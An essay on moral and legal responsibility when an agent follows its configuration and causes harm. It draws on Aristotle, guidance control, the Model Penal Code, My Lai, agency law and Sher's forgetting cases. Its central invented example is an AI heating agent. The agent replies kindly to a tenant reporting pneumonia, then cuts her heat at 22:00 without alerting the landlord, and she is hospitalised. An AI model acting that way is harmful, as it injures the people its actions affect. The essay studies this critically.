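# Who is to blame when an agent follows its configuration and its failure of judgment causes harm

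## What blame requires and what a configuration settles

An agent is a person or an AI system that acts on someone else's behalf and chooses at least some of its own steps. Examples include a night nurse working from a care plan and a program built on a language model that reads a landlord's mail and runs the boiler. An agent's configuration is the training or code, standing instructions, permissions and assigned goal that other people use to set much of its behavior in advance. Sometimes an agent follows its configuration exactly and still harms someone, because it did not act on a fact that a reasonable person would have acted on. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about who is responsible when the agent is human. The question is harder for AI agents, because most philosophers and lawyers hold that software cannot be at fault. There are also several people behind the software, who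 often don't know each other and usually aren't watching when the harm happens.

In an invented case, a landlord runs an AI agent that answers tenants' messages and controls the heating in a block of twelve flats. To save gas, the landlord has instructed it to turn the heating off from 22:00 to 06:00. The agent can switch the boiler on at any hour and can text the landlord. One January night the temperature outside falls to minus nine. At 21:40 a tenant writes that she has pneumonia and is in bed. The agent replies to wish her a quick recovery, then turns the heating off at 22:00. In the morning an ambulance takes her to hospital with hypothermia.

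This looks like faithful execution, meaning that the agent acted as its configuration specified. It was also a failure of judgment, because a human caretaker with the same timetable and the same message would have left the boiler on, or at least rung the landlord. The other parties are the software firm that made the agent (the developer), the landlord who configured and runs it (the operator), and the tenant who writes to it (a user).

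### Four questions about one night

People who ask who is responsible for the tenant's injury may be asking different things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes responsibility as causation, legal liability, moral fault, and the duties of a role, using a scheme taken from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causation is the easiest condition of blame to establish, but it settles the least about who is to blame. Under one test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The agent's command to the boiler meets this test, as do the landlord's timetable, the frost, the pneumonia and the firm's decision to sell the product. But nobody is at fault merely for causing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch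 and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it would be odd to blame them.

Blame means holding someone morally at fault for what they did or failed to do. For Porter and colleagues, the event must first be attributable to the person, meaning they brought it about voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it. The person must also have fallen short of a moral duty, or of the care and respect that people generally owe each other.

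Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually with money, and either liability or blame can exist without the other. In common-law countries a negligence claim has four parts: the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, breached it, thereby caused the harm, and the harm was of a sort the duty covered. How much care the law demands, and of whom, varies from statute to statute. These requirements are fairly close to those for blame. But an employer can also have to pay for an employee's wrongs, and a manufacturer can have to pay for a defective product under strict liability, which applies even to someone who took all reasonable care. So a blameless party may owe the tenant compensation. If the tenant had spent that night at her sister's, nobody would have an injury to sue over, but the landlord who set the timetable would have been just as careless.

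Last, someone has to explain what happened and put it right. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) reports that the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI expresses the duties of a role as a question: "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?" The words in brackets extend the question to duties after the accident. The landlord must restore the heat, change the timetable and tell the tenant the truth, and the firm must hand over its logs and look into the model, even if neither did anything wrong. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but not duties, so on their view the agent could not owe anyone an account of why it cut the heat, though it could probably draft a decent one.

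### Control and knowledge

The conditions for blame go back to Aristotle, who argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that praise and blame apply to voluntary actions, and that an action is involuntary when it is done under compulsion or from ignorance.

Aristotle counts an act as compelled only when its cause lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when the wind carries a man off. A sailor who throws cargo overboard in a storm would rather not do it, but Aristotle thinks the act is closer to voluntary, because the sailor chooses it in the circumstances. An instruction seldom meets this standard for compulsion, because it gives the agent a reason to act rather than moving the agent by force.

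Aristotle holds that ignorance excuses only when it concerns the particulars of an act: what one is doing, to whom, with what instrument, and to what end. For example, someone might give a sick man a drink to save him and kill him instead, or thrust with a spear believing its point is blunted with a button. Ignorance of what is right does not excuse, nor does ignorance caused by carelessness. Aristotle mentions penalties that were doubled for offences committed while drunk because the offender could have avoided getting drunk. Philosophers now use the term "tracing" for explaining blame for a later harm by an earlier fault.

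Modern writers usually treat a control condition and a knowledge condition as jointly sufficient for praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains the knowledge condition with the example of John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. On a natural first account, John is directly to blame only if he was aware of what he was doing (he may have taken the button for a light switch), what made it wrong, and what might follow. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he had an alternative. The same questions can be asked about the landlord, who knew that the timetable would cut the heat and that flats get cold in January, but was asleep at 21:40 and did not know about the pneumonia.

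For control, the most influential account of its kind is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's, from their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They do not require that the agent could have done otherwise. They require what they call guidance control: the action must come from the agent's own mechanism, meaning the process that actually produces the action, and that mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, lay out the parts:

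- Receptivity. There are possible situations in which a sufficient reason to act differently exists, the same mechanism is at work, and the agent recognises the reason. Some of these reasons must be moral ones, and the situations must form an understandable pattern. A concert-goer who would see that $5 million is too much for a ticket, but not that $6 million is, fails this test.
- Reactivity. There is at least one such situation in which the agent recognises the reason and acts differently because of it.

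A developer can apply this test to the heating agent by rerunning the night with different messages, such as a tenant's report of a freezing pipe or a smell of gas. If the agent cuts the heat at 22:00 regardless of the message, it is no more than a timer, and the control lies with whoever set it. If it keeps the heat on for the freezing pipe and turns the boiler off early for the gas, it shows something like the pattern Fischer and Ravizza require. The developer can run thousands of such nights, but for a human caretaker the test remains a thought experiment because nobody can rerun the caretaker's night.

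Todd and Tognazzini think the account has a gap. They imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot see that yours is. His mechanism passes both tests, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. One repair they consider is to require that the agent be able to recognise the specific reason that was present. A trained model could easily have a similar blind spot, responding to pipes and gas but never to illness. If so, good general behaviour would not show that the agent had control on the night in question. The question would then be whether the developer had looked for the blind spot before selling the product.

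Porter and colleagues would not blame the agent even if it passed every one of these tests, because they hold that AI systems are not voluntary actors and cannot choose to act otherwise. Their conclusion may be right, but this reason for it is weak if Fischer and Ravizza are right that blame does not require the ability to do otherwise. The requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own seems a better reason. Fischer and Ravizza hold that this depends partly on how the agent came to have the mechanism, and it is at best unclear whether an agent whose dispositions all came from someone else's training meets the requirement.

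An agent that fails at this level is what philosophers call exempt, as a small child is, rather than excused, as an ordinary adult is after a pure accident. Exempting the agent does not clear the humans of blame. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, traces responsibility to two groups who delegate to a machine: those who design, constrain and approve it, and those who hand it the work on the ground. In the heating case these are the firm and the landlord. Porter would blame them if they were negligent or if the purpose of delegating did not justify the risk they imposed on others. Philosophers who find such tracing unconvincing worry about a responsibility gap, a harm for which blame seems called for although nobody meets the conditions for it.

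### Intending, foreseeing, and being able to foresee

The landlord intended to cut the heat, but that leaves open what effect on the tenant, if any, the landlord intended. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes these states of mind more precisely than ordinary speech does, and its distinctions are useful even where nobody has committed a crime.

A landlord who hopes the cold will make the tenant ill enough to leave injures her purposely, because the injury is the landlord's "conscious object". A landlord who doesn't want to injure her but knows that injury is practically certain injures her knowingly. One who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" is reckless. One who is unaware of the risk but should be aware of it is negligent, though for criminal purposes the Model Penal Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care.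 Purpose, knowledge and recklessness depend on the landlord's actual state of mind, whereas negligence depends on what the landlord should have been aware of.

In the case as told, the landlord wrote the timetable with gas bills in mind. The landlord intended the act but neither intended nor foresaw the injury. The landlord could have foreseen it, because hard frost is common in January and someone among twelve households is often ill. That is negligence in the everyday sense, though perhaps not gross negligence, since many people turn the heating down at night.

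The principle of double effect would not excuse the landlord, even if the harm was only a side effect. Under this principle, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause it as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* warns against reading this as a general excuse. The good aim must be weighty enough to offset the harm, and plausible versions also require the person to look for less harmful ways to achieve it. Saving a night's gas is a small benefit compared with the harm of hypothermia, and lowering the thermostat to 16 degrees would have saved some of that gas.

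A harder question is how precise the foresight has to be. Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, hold that a person is to blame for a consequence only if they believed that an event of exactly that kind could follow. Others, including Fischer and Tognazzini, think it is enough to have believed that someone might come to harm, and many writers ask only whether the person could reasonably have foreseen it. Neither the landlord nor the firm imagined that an agent would wish a sick woman well and then turn off her radiators, so if blame requires exact foresight, neither is to blame for the harm. A looser standard is surely better here, because the exact way an AI agent does damage is nearly always a surprise, and requiring people to foresee it would excuse almost everyone.

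The agent had received the message, but it is far from clear that a model that has processed a sentence is thereby aware of what the sentence means for its next action. The same question is unsettled for people, as disputes over blame for failing to notice show. Antill's *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* contrasts the Code's sorting by states of mind with the view that culpability lies in how responsive a person's reasoning is. Responsiveness is much easier to investigate in software, because a developer can vary the message and observe what the boiler does, while there is no agreed way to establish what a model knowingly did.

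### Who writes a configuration

Different people set the four layers of the heating agent's configuration. The developer trained the model, which gave it general dispositions, such as how readily it defers and what it treats as an emergency. The landlord wrote the standing instructions, including the timetable, and granted permissions, such as access to the boiler and the phone, within the limits of the firm's software. The landlord also set the goal of cheaper heating, although in other products a user sets a new goal with each request. Porter and colleagues say that an engineer typically defines an AI system's tasks. That description fits their example of a crewless ship better than it fits an agent that a landlord can set up in an afternoon by typing a paragraph.

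OpenAI describes a similar division for its own models. It publishes a Model Spec, a description of how it wants the models to behave, and revised it on 29 October 2026. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports, OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains the models to respect them; developers direct applications within those boundaries; users direct the work within both. (OpenAI's "developers" are the people who build applications on its models, so many of them are operators in the sense used for the landlord.)

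The layers can conflict. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants its models to "exercise good judgment" where instructions do not explicitly address a situation, while staying faithful to human intent. The Spec also covers the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions and the circumstances of the people they affect. If the heating agent ran on such a model, it followed the landlord's timetable but fell short of the developer's description. A trained model may also differ from its developer's description. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". So anyone who defends an agent by pointing to its configuration has to say which layer they mean and, if it is the developer's, whether they mean what the developer wrote or what the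 training produced.

The defence also changes its meaning with the form of the instruction.

"Cut the heat from 22:00 to 06:00" is a fixed rule. Anyone can check whether the agent followed it, and its author could have predicted to the minute what the agent would do. Saying that the agent followed its configuration is informative here, mostly as evidence of the author's responsibility, because the author chose to cut the heat every night the rule applied, including freezing nights.

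Suppose instead the landlord had written: "You are a thrifty, no-nonsense building manager who doesn't let tenants talk you into extra heating." Cutting the heat on a sick tenant fits the character this describes, but so does leaving it on, since a thrifty manager need not be cruel. The landlord made a kind of conduct more likely without choosing any particular act, and is answerable for that tendency. How the agent got from the tendency to cutting the heat depends a good deal on its training.

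Suppose instead that the landlord had written only "Keep the gas bill under £900 a month." Then no human chose the night-time cut. Aristotle observes that we deliberate about means, not ends; a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. An agent given only a goal does this deliberation about means. Almost anything that lowers the bill counts as following the configuration, including things no decent person would do, so saying that the agent followed its configuration is almost no defence of the particular act. The landlord can truthfully deny having ordered the cut, but still has to explain why the agent had so few limits on how it could lower the bill.

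### Changing one fact at a time

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2024 paper, cites a framework by Franklin and colleagues with nine factors in attributing responsibility, including role, knowledge, objective foreseeability, capability and intent. Varying the heating case shows how much some of these matter. In each variation below, the heat goes off and the tenant ends up in hospital, so a strict liability rule might well make the same party pay every time, but who is to blame changes from one variation to another.

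If the landlord adds "unless a tenant reports that she is ill" and the agent cuts the heat anyway, the agent is no longer following its configuration faithfully. The landlord saw the danger and provided for it, so the landlord is to blame for little beyond trusting the agent with the job. The next question is whether the firm's testing should have shown that the model skips plain exceptions. If the landlord instead adds "whatever tenants say", the landlord has thought about complaints and decided in advance to ignore them all, though some were bound to be serious. That is close to recklessness. The agent's lapse seems smaller by comparison, but the agent could still have sent a text, and a human caretaker who obeyed such an order in silence would still bear some blame.

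The next version restores the original timetable and adds an earlier complaint. The winter before, another tenant had written to the landlord that her flat fell to nine degrees overnight and her child got sick. The landlord read the letter and changed nothing. The agent's configuration and its behaviour on the January night are identical to those in the first version. But the landlord, who in that version only should have known of the risk, now knew of it and carried on. It matters just as much who received the complaint. If a tenant in a different building with the same software had complained to the firm instead, the firm would be the party that knew, and the landlord might fairly object that nobody had passed on the warning.

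If a spam filter had blocked the tenant's message, the agent could not have known she was ill, so it would not have failed in judgment, at least about her illness. Aristotle would call this ignorance of the particulars and pardon it. The landlord would still be at fault for the original carelessness about frost. If the landlord had also seen the filter block tenants' messages before and left it running, the agent's ignorance would be the result of that carelessness, and the landlord would be at fault for it too.

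Those changes all shift blame mainly through knowledge, but control can shift it too. If the message arrives but the landlord has locked the timetable and withheld permission to text, the agent knows about the problem but can only read and reply. Porter and colleagues hold that an assigned responsibility should be practically achievable for whoever carries it, and this one is not. The landlord has given tenants an emergency address without connecting it to any means of getting help, and the tenant, who gets a kind answer within a minute, has every reason to think help is coming.

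## Two human cases: obeying an order and failing to notice

People also cause harm by following orders and by failing to think of something that mattered. Military courts have long judged soldiers who obeyed criminal orders, and philosophers have argued for decades about people who hurt someone through forgetting. The case of the heating agent that left a sick tenant in the cold resembles both. The agent kept to the landlord's timetable and didn't adjust the boiler in response to the message about pneumonia.

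### The lieutenant at My Lai

On 16 March 1968, First Lieutenant William Calley led his platoon into My Lai, a village in South Vietnam. The soldiers met no gunfire and found only unarmed men, women and children. They gathered the villagers into groups, and Calley and some of his men shot them. A court-martial convicted Calley of the premeditated murder of 22 people and of assaulting a child about two years old with intent to murder. It sentenced him to life in March 1971, and in August a general cut the term to twenty years, as the Fifth Circuit's *Calley v. Callaway* (1975) recounts.

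The US Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in December 1973. Calley's main defence was that his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had ordered him to kill everyone in the village. Calley testified that Medina gave the order at a briefing the day before, and told him over the radio on the day to "waste them". Medina denied both. He testified that when someone asked about killing women and children, he said no and told the men to use common sense. Other witnesses partly supported each version of the briefing. In the court's lead opinion in *United States v. Calley*, Judge Quinn points out that the verdict does not reveal which man the court-martial believed. The defence of obedience matters only if Calley told the truth. If Medina did, Calley had been told to use his judgment, so the killings were not a faithful execution of his instructions.

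The trial judge told the members of the court-martial that any order to kill unresisting captives was illegal, but that this alone did not make Calley guilty. Soldiers learn to obey, and armies depend on their obedience, but a soldier is also "a reasoning agent", who must respond "not as a machine, but as a person". The members first had to decide whether Calley actually knew that the order was unlawful, and could consider his rank, schooling, training and experience. If they were not sure that he knew, they had to decide whether "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it in the same circumstances. Proof of either defeated the defence. The American military still uses this test, in a rule of the Manual for Courts-Martial that War on the Rocks quotes.

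On appeal, Calley's lawyers asked for a more lenient test from older cases, under which obedience should excuse a soldier unless the order's illegality would be plain to a person of "the commonest understanding". Quinn thought the choice of test could not have mattered, because anyone would know that an order to kill infants was illegal. Judge Duncan, concurring at the U.S. Court of Military Appeals, accepted that other standards might be fairer but did not think the one used at trial had been unfair to Calley.

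Chief Judge Darden, dissenting in *United States v. Calley*, objected that a court could use the ordinary-man test to convict a slow-witted but dutiful soldier for what was really simple negligence. He wanted the court-martial members to reject the defence only if they found both that almost everyone in the armed forces would have immediately recognised the order as unlawful, and that this particular soldier should have recognised it, given his age, grade, intelligence, experience and training. Darden has a point about slow-witted soldiers, but it probably would not have saved Calley, who admitted at trial that he knew he had to treat prisoners with respect. Calley also knew that the usual procedure was to question villagers, release those who could account for themselves and send the rest back for further examination.

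### Why an order excuses some acts and not others

The usual argument for excusing soldiers who follow orders is that armies need obedience. Quinn quotes an 1867 judgment, *McCall v. McDowell*, which warned that if soldiers could obey or not as they saw fit, the camp would become "a debating school". A soldier who is unsure about an order is also in an unfair position, since one court may punish him for disobeying it and another for obeying. These arguments explain why a legal system might want to be lenient, but not why the soldier would be any less to blame.

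The better explanation is that an order changes what a soldier can reasonably believe. A gunner given coordinates usually cannot see the target, but the officer who chose it may know that the building is an ammunition store. The order is therefore some evidence that a lawful reason exists, and a gunner who relies on it makes a reasonable mistake if the building turns out to be a school. Calley, by contrast, stood within five feet of the people he shot at the irrigation ditch. Nothing Medina could have known would have made it lawful to kill captive children, so the order gave Calley no information about whether the act was wrong.

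This also explains why courts treat orders of doubtful legality differently from obviously criminal ones. Quinn accepted that nobody can expect a soldier under the stress of combat to make "a refined legal judgment" where lawyers might disagree. The more plainly criminal an order is, the less reasonable it is for the soldier to assume that a superior has a good reason for it.

The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which states adopted in 1998, has a similar rule in Article 33. *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* gives the text. An order does not relieve a person of responsibility for a crime unless three conditions all hold:

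- The person had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior who gave the order.
- The person did not know that the order was unlawful.
- The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence is available mainly for war crimes.

Fin-Jasper Langmack, a German government lawyer writing in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, describes Article 33 as an awkward compromise between two camps of negotiators. One camp, led by the United States, wanted a limited defence for soldiers who must act on orders they can't easily check. The other held that obedience never excuses an international crime, although duress or a genuine mistake might. The second position goes back to the Nuremberg Tribunal, and the Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein defended it all his life, according to Articles of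 War's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024). The court first ruled on Article 33 in its judgment against Al Hassan, a member of the armed group that governed Timbuktu. It held that the defence is open only to people who commit a crime themselves, not to people who assist in one. Langmack thinks this makes little sense, because a soldier ordered to send fuel from a distant base may be even less able to judge what it is for.

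The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since both would excuse the gunner. Vallini (2026), in *Guidance orders coercive orders*, accepts the defence but denies that an order ever justifies a crime. In Vallini's view, an order can only excuse the person who obeys it, through a mistake of fact or law, through duress, or because training has made obedience instinctive. This seems right about blame. An order reduces a soldier's fault only if it affected his knowledge or his freedom to choose.

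### Why the commander's guilt does not replace the soldier's

If Medina gave the order, he was at least as guilty as Calley, but neither man's guilt would reduce the other's. Each would be to blame for what he himself knew and chose. Some criminal codes spell this out. Under Article 51 of the Italian Penal Code, a public official who orders a crime is always liable for it (Sergio 2026, *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful order*). The person who carries out the order is also liable, unless a factual mistake led them to think it was lawful or the law did not allow them to question it.

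Two men under Calley's command show that a soldier can still refuse an order. At the ditch, Private First Class James Dursi refused Calley's order to shoot. Specialist Robert Maples would not hand over his machine gun. *United States, United States v. William L. Calley, Jr*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross, includes a question for students about whether a lieutenant should have seen that the order was unlawful if a private could.

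Calley left Private First Class Paul Meadlo guarding a group of thirty to forty villagers with the words "You know what to do". Meadlo gave this vague instruction a decent meaning and took it as an order to guard them. Calley came back, asked why they were not dead yet, and said that he wanted them dead. Meadlo then fired. Because Calley had made the order explicit, he bore far more responsibility for what Meadlo did than if Meadlo had misunderstood him. But Meadlo could see the same people in front of him, and he was still to blame for shooting them.

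### The employee's duties

In ordinary working life, the relevant American law is the law of agency, which the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises for courts. Under this law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control.

Such an agent must interpret the principal's lawful instructions as well as comply with them. Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), sets out how. If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning applies. Otherwise the agent must read it as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context and any circumstances that have come to the agent's notice. In the casebook's example, Paul hires Adam to sign contracts for some first-edition gaming books. The seller turns out to have bullied Paul at school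 and has slipped in a clause that sends Paul's old claims over the bullying to arbitration. Adam's instructions literally cover any contract for the books, but no reasonable person would think Paul wanted him to sign that one, so Adam has no authority to do it.

A human caretaker would have to read the landlord's timetable in the same way. The landlord wanted to save gas, but the caretaker had notice that a tenant had pneumonia, and a reasonable caretaker would doubt that the landlord meant the timetable to apply that night. So a human agent who says "I only did what the instruction said" has not yet shown that he did what the principal wanted.

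But section 2.02 protects the principal's wishes, not the tenant. If the caretaker knew that the landlord wanted the heat off whatever happened to the tenants, leaving it off would be the correct reading of the instruction. The tenant could then rely on the rule that agents are liable for their own torts, the civil wrongs for which a victim can sue. The agent is liable whether or not the principal is too, which Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025) calls the easy part of the subject. A New York appeal court applied the rule in April 2026 to a customer who said that a facial treatment had injured her. The New York Appellate Digest's *The Fact That the Employer May Be Vicariously Liable* (2026) reports that a lower court had dismissed her claim against the employee who gave the treatment because the employer might have to pay, and that the appeal court reinstated it.

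Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, the employer is also liable for torts that employees commit while doing their assigned work or otherwise acting under the employer's control. The employer is not liable if the employee was on a "frolic", an independent course of conduct not meant to serve the employer at all. So a tenant injured by a human caretaker could probably sue both the caretaker and the landlord.

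She could not do this with a program, because under the Restatement a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. Deborah DeMott, who drafted the Restatement as its Reporter, explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that only a person can fill either role, a category that includes companies and governments but not software. The common law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, much like a typewriter or a fax machine. DeMott adds that a program that malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated is not like an employee on a frolic. The landlord therefore could not escape liability by arguing that the heating agent had acted on its own.

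This may leave the tenant worse off too, because an employer is vicariously liable only if an employee has committed a tort, and a typewriter cannot commit one. She would probably have to show that the landlord was careless or that the firm's product was defective.

DeMott was writing about programs that traded within fixed limits, and a typewriter is a strained comparison for software that reads mail and decides what to do about it. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, nevertheless reach much the same conclusion about current systems. They argue that AI agents are still software and that courts should not apply agency law to them directly. Instead, they want engineers to use agency law as a list of harms to design against, for instance by training agents to avoid conflicts of interest and limiting what agents can do through their interfaces with other programs.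 On their approach, the human agent's duty to interpret instructions sensibly could become a design standard for developers, but the software would not owe that duty to anyone.

### The woman who forgot her dog

Calley saw everything he needed to see. Darden's slow-witted soldier is a harder case, because he misses something others would have noticed, and it is not obvious that missing something is a moral fault.

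The American philosopher George Sher illustrates this problem in his 2009 book *Who Knew?*. In his best-known example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alessandra drives to her children's school on a very hot day with the family's border collie, Sheba, in the back of the van. Collecting the children has never taken long, so she leaves Sheba there. Inside, she spends several hours sorting out a dispute about misbehaviour, a badly chosen punishment and a muddle in the school office, and never thinks of Sheba. When she returns, the dog is unconscious from the heat.

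Most people blame Alessandra, but it is hard to say what for. She loves the dog, so her lapse did not come from malice or indifference. Leaving a dog for a few minutes is not obviously wrong, and she had no reason to expect trouble at the school. During the hours when Sheba was in danger, Alessandra never decided to leave her there, because the thought did not occur to her.

### Looking for an earlier fault

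One way to explain why someone is to blame for harm they caused in ignorance is to look for something they did earlier that left them ignorant. In 1983, Holly Smith coined the term "benighting act" for an act or omission of this kind. For example, John started the treadmill under Mary because he mistook its button for a light switch. He might earlier have thrown away the gym's operating booklet unread, or walked past a sign describing what the button did. If he was to blame for that, it would explain why his ignorance is no excuse.

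Most philosophers hold that people who are to blame for their ignorance are also to blame for what they do because of it, but Smith has questioned whether the blame carries over. Suppose two new employees throw the booklet away, and only one of them presses the button while someone is on the treadmill. If the fault lies wholly in throwing the booklet away, the two are equally to blame, even though one of them broke Mary's arm. Many people find that hard to accept. Someone who takes Smith's side can reply that the employees differ only in luck, and that Mary's claim to compensation is a matter of liability, which does depend on the injury.

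Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen took the search for an earlier fault further and arrived at a startling result. Their argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* also sets out, runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who does wrong without realising it is to blame only if they are to blame for not realising it.
2. Nobody can decide directly what to believe or notice, so blame for ignorance has to come from an earlier act that caused it.
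3. The earlier act must meet the same standard: either the person knew it was wrong, or they were to blame for not knowing.
4. The chain therefore has to end in an act that the person knew to be wrong when they did it. If it does not, nobody is to blame.

In Alessandra's case the chain never leads back to a knowing wrong, so she is blameless. Most other careless people would be blameless too. Zimmerman thinks that ignorance seldom starts with a knowing wrong. Rosen concludes that such wrongs are nearly impossible to identify, because even the wrongdoer can rarely tell whether he acted against his own judgment or talked himself out of it just beforehand. Both also apply the argument to moral ignorance. They would excuse a soldier who, through no fault of his own, sincerely believed he was allowed to kill captives, whereas Quinn held that Calley must be presumed to know he was not.

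William FitzPatrick, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, attacks the third step with the example of Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are merely aggressive. Potter has never knowingly done wrong, but he is arrogant and incurious, dismisses criticism, and has had every opportunity to learn better. FitzPatrick holds that this is enough to make Potter's ignorance his own fault. Neil Levy, who shares Zimmerman and Rosen's conclusion, replies that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could decide to do by reasoning from their existing beliefs. Potter sees nothing wrong with his attitude, so his beliefs give him no reason to change it. Levy's reply is consistent, but it is very hard to accept because it implies that the more completely a person has stopped considering other people, the safer that person is from blame.

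Levy's second reply applies to cases like Alessandra's. He suggests that people blame her because they see the unconscious dog and wrongly infer that she cannot have cared enough. In 2019, Murray and colleagues tested ordinary people's judgments about forgetting and found that these depended mainly on whether the person had had an adequate opportunity to remember, and less on how much the person seemed to care. This weakens Levy's explanation of why the judgments would be wrong, though it does not prove that they are correct.

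Tracing also has trouble with foresight. Manuel Vargas points out that in many cases where we want to trace blame back, the person could not have foreseen the later harm at the earlier time. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, argues that this difficulty shrinks when we look more closely at how much knowledge responsibility requires. If it is enough that Alessandra could have foreseen some harm to a dog in a hot van, it does not matter that she could not have foreseen a quarrel in the school office. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless also look for an earlier fault, and say there usually is one in cases like hers, because a person who leaves an animal in a hot car knows she may get distracted and could set an alarm. This seems plausible for many real cases of forgetting. In Sher's version, however, the fault would be very small, since most careful people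 would not think to set an alarm for a five-minute errand.

### Whether she could have remembered

H.L.A. Hart did not think an earlier fault was necessary. In essays collected in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), he argued that what matters is whether people had the normal capacity to do what the law requires and a fair opportunity to use it. For negligence, he asked whether the person failed to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and whether this person, with their actual capacities, could have taken them. If the answer to both is yes, "I didn't think" is no excuse. Darden's test for soldiers has almost the same structure, with a general standard followed by a check on the individual.

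On this account, Alessandra is to blame if she was able to keep the dog in mind and nothing at the school made that unreasonably hard. Sher describes the muddle as distracting but not overwhelming, so Alessandra is probably to blame.

Many people have opposed Hart's view, before and since. Alexander Greenberg's *What does it say about me* lists sceptics about blame for negligence from J.W.C. Turner in 1936 to Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd in 2011. One of them, Kimberly Ferzan, explains the difficulty in a 2010 review of Sher's book for Jotwell. A person who has forgotten something is not attending to it, so she has no direct control over whether it comes back to mind. Alessandra could have taken some step beforehand, but in the middle of the argument she could not have decided to do anything that would have made her remember. Having a good memory in general would not have given her control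 at that moment.

Defenders of Hart's approach answer that this idea of control is too narrow. An experienced driver checks the mirrors and brakes for a cyclist without deciding to, but is still in control of the car. Samuel Murray describes a capacity for vigilance, by which people bring relevant things to mind at the right time, and argues that it gives them direct control over how aware they are. This is a good answer for drivers and nurses, who can get better at noticing with practice. It is less convincing for a single lapse by somebody whose vigilance is normally fine, because the question is why it failed that time. Still, for judging carelessness in practice, Hart's account seems better than the search for an earlier fault, because it excuses people who really could not have done better but not those who merely stopped thinking about others.

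Civil courts make fewer allowances than Hart does. According to a second review in Jotwell, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes remarked that the courts of Heaven may forgive a person who was born "hasty and awkward", but that a court hearing a negligence claim will not. A clumsy person who does their best may have to pay for the damage even if, on Hart's view, they are not to blame for it.

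### Whether the lapse was hers

Sher thinks that "she should have known" is not enough to explain why Alessandra is to blame. The phrase means that she fell short of a standard, as anyone does who forgets something important, but it doesn't explain what connects the failure to her. He therefore adds a causal condition. A person can be responsible for a wrong she was not aware of if she had evidence that it was wrong, if her failure to recognise it fell below a standard that applied to her, and if her own attitudes, dispositions and traits caused the failure. The standard applies only to things she had the capacity to recognise. Alessandra forgot the dog because of the way her own mind works, perhaps because she tends to throw herself into a quarrel. Her forgetting need not show that she cared too little about the dog.

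Sher argues against what he calls the searchlight view, which holds that people are responsible only for what they are conscious of when they act. He thinks this view appeals to people because, when we decide what to do, we can consider only what we are aware of. But we usually assign blame afterwards and from the outside, and then we have no reason to restrict ourselves to what the person had in mind.

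The causal condition is too easy to meet. Nearly everything people do comes from their dispositions somehow, including much that nobody would blame them for. Ferzan wonders whether Sher is blaming Alessandra's act, her character or her whole psychological make-up. Matthew Talbert, in *Unwitting Behavior and Responsibility* (2011), agrees with much of the book but worries that it may justify only a superficial kind of responsibility. Neal Tognazzini raises a related doubt in *Who Knew?* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). He discusses another of Sher's characters, Julian, a ferry pilot who daydreams about his girlfriend and runs onto charted rocks. Julian is certainly responsible, but that might mean that he should lose his licence, that his friends should think less of him, or that he deserves punishment, and these may require different degrees of awareness.

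Sher can answer that the causal condition is never enough by itself, since the lapse must also fall below a standard that the person was capable of meeting. That rules out blaming a blind man for not seeing. But it also makes blame depend mostly on the person's capacity, which puts Sher nearer to Hart than his talk of constitutive traits suggests. Tognazzini's doubt remains. It may well be fair to take away Julian's licence on grounds that would not justify sending him to prison.

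### What both cases take for granted

Calley's judges and Alessandra's critics all assume that the person they are judging could have recognised the reason that counted and acted on it, and they seldom have to prove it. Quinn could say that even the most ignorant man in the army must be presumed to know that he could not kill those villagers, because almost all adults know this. Nobody asks for evidence that Alessandra understands what heat does to a dog. She would have run to the van if she had remembered Sheba.

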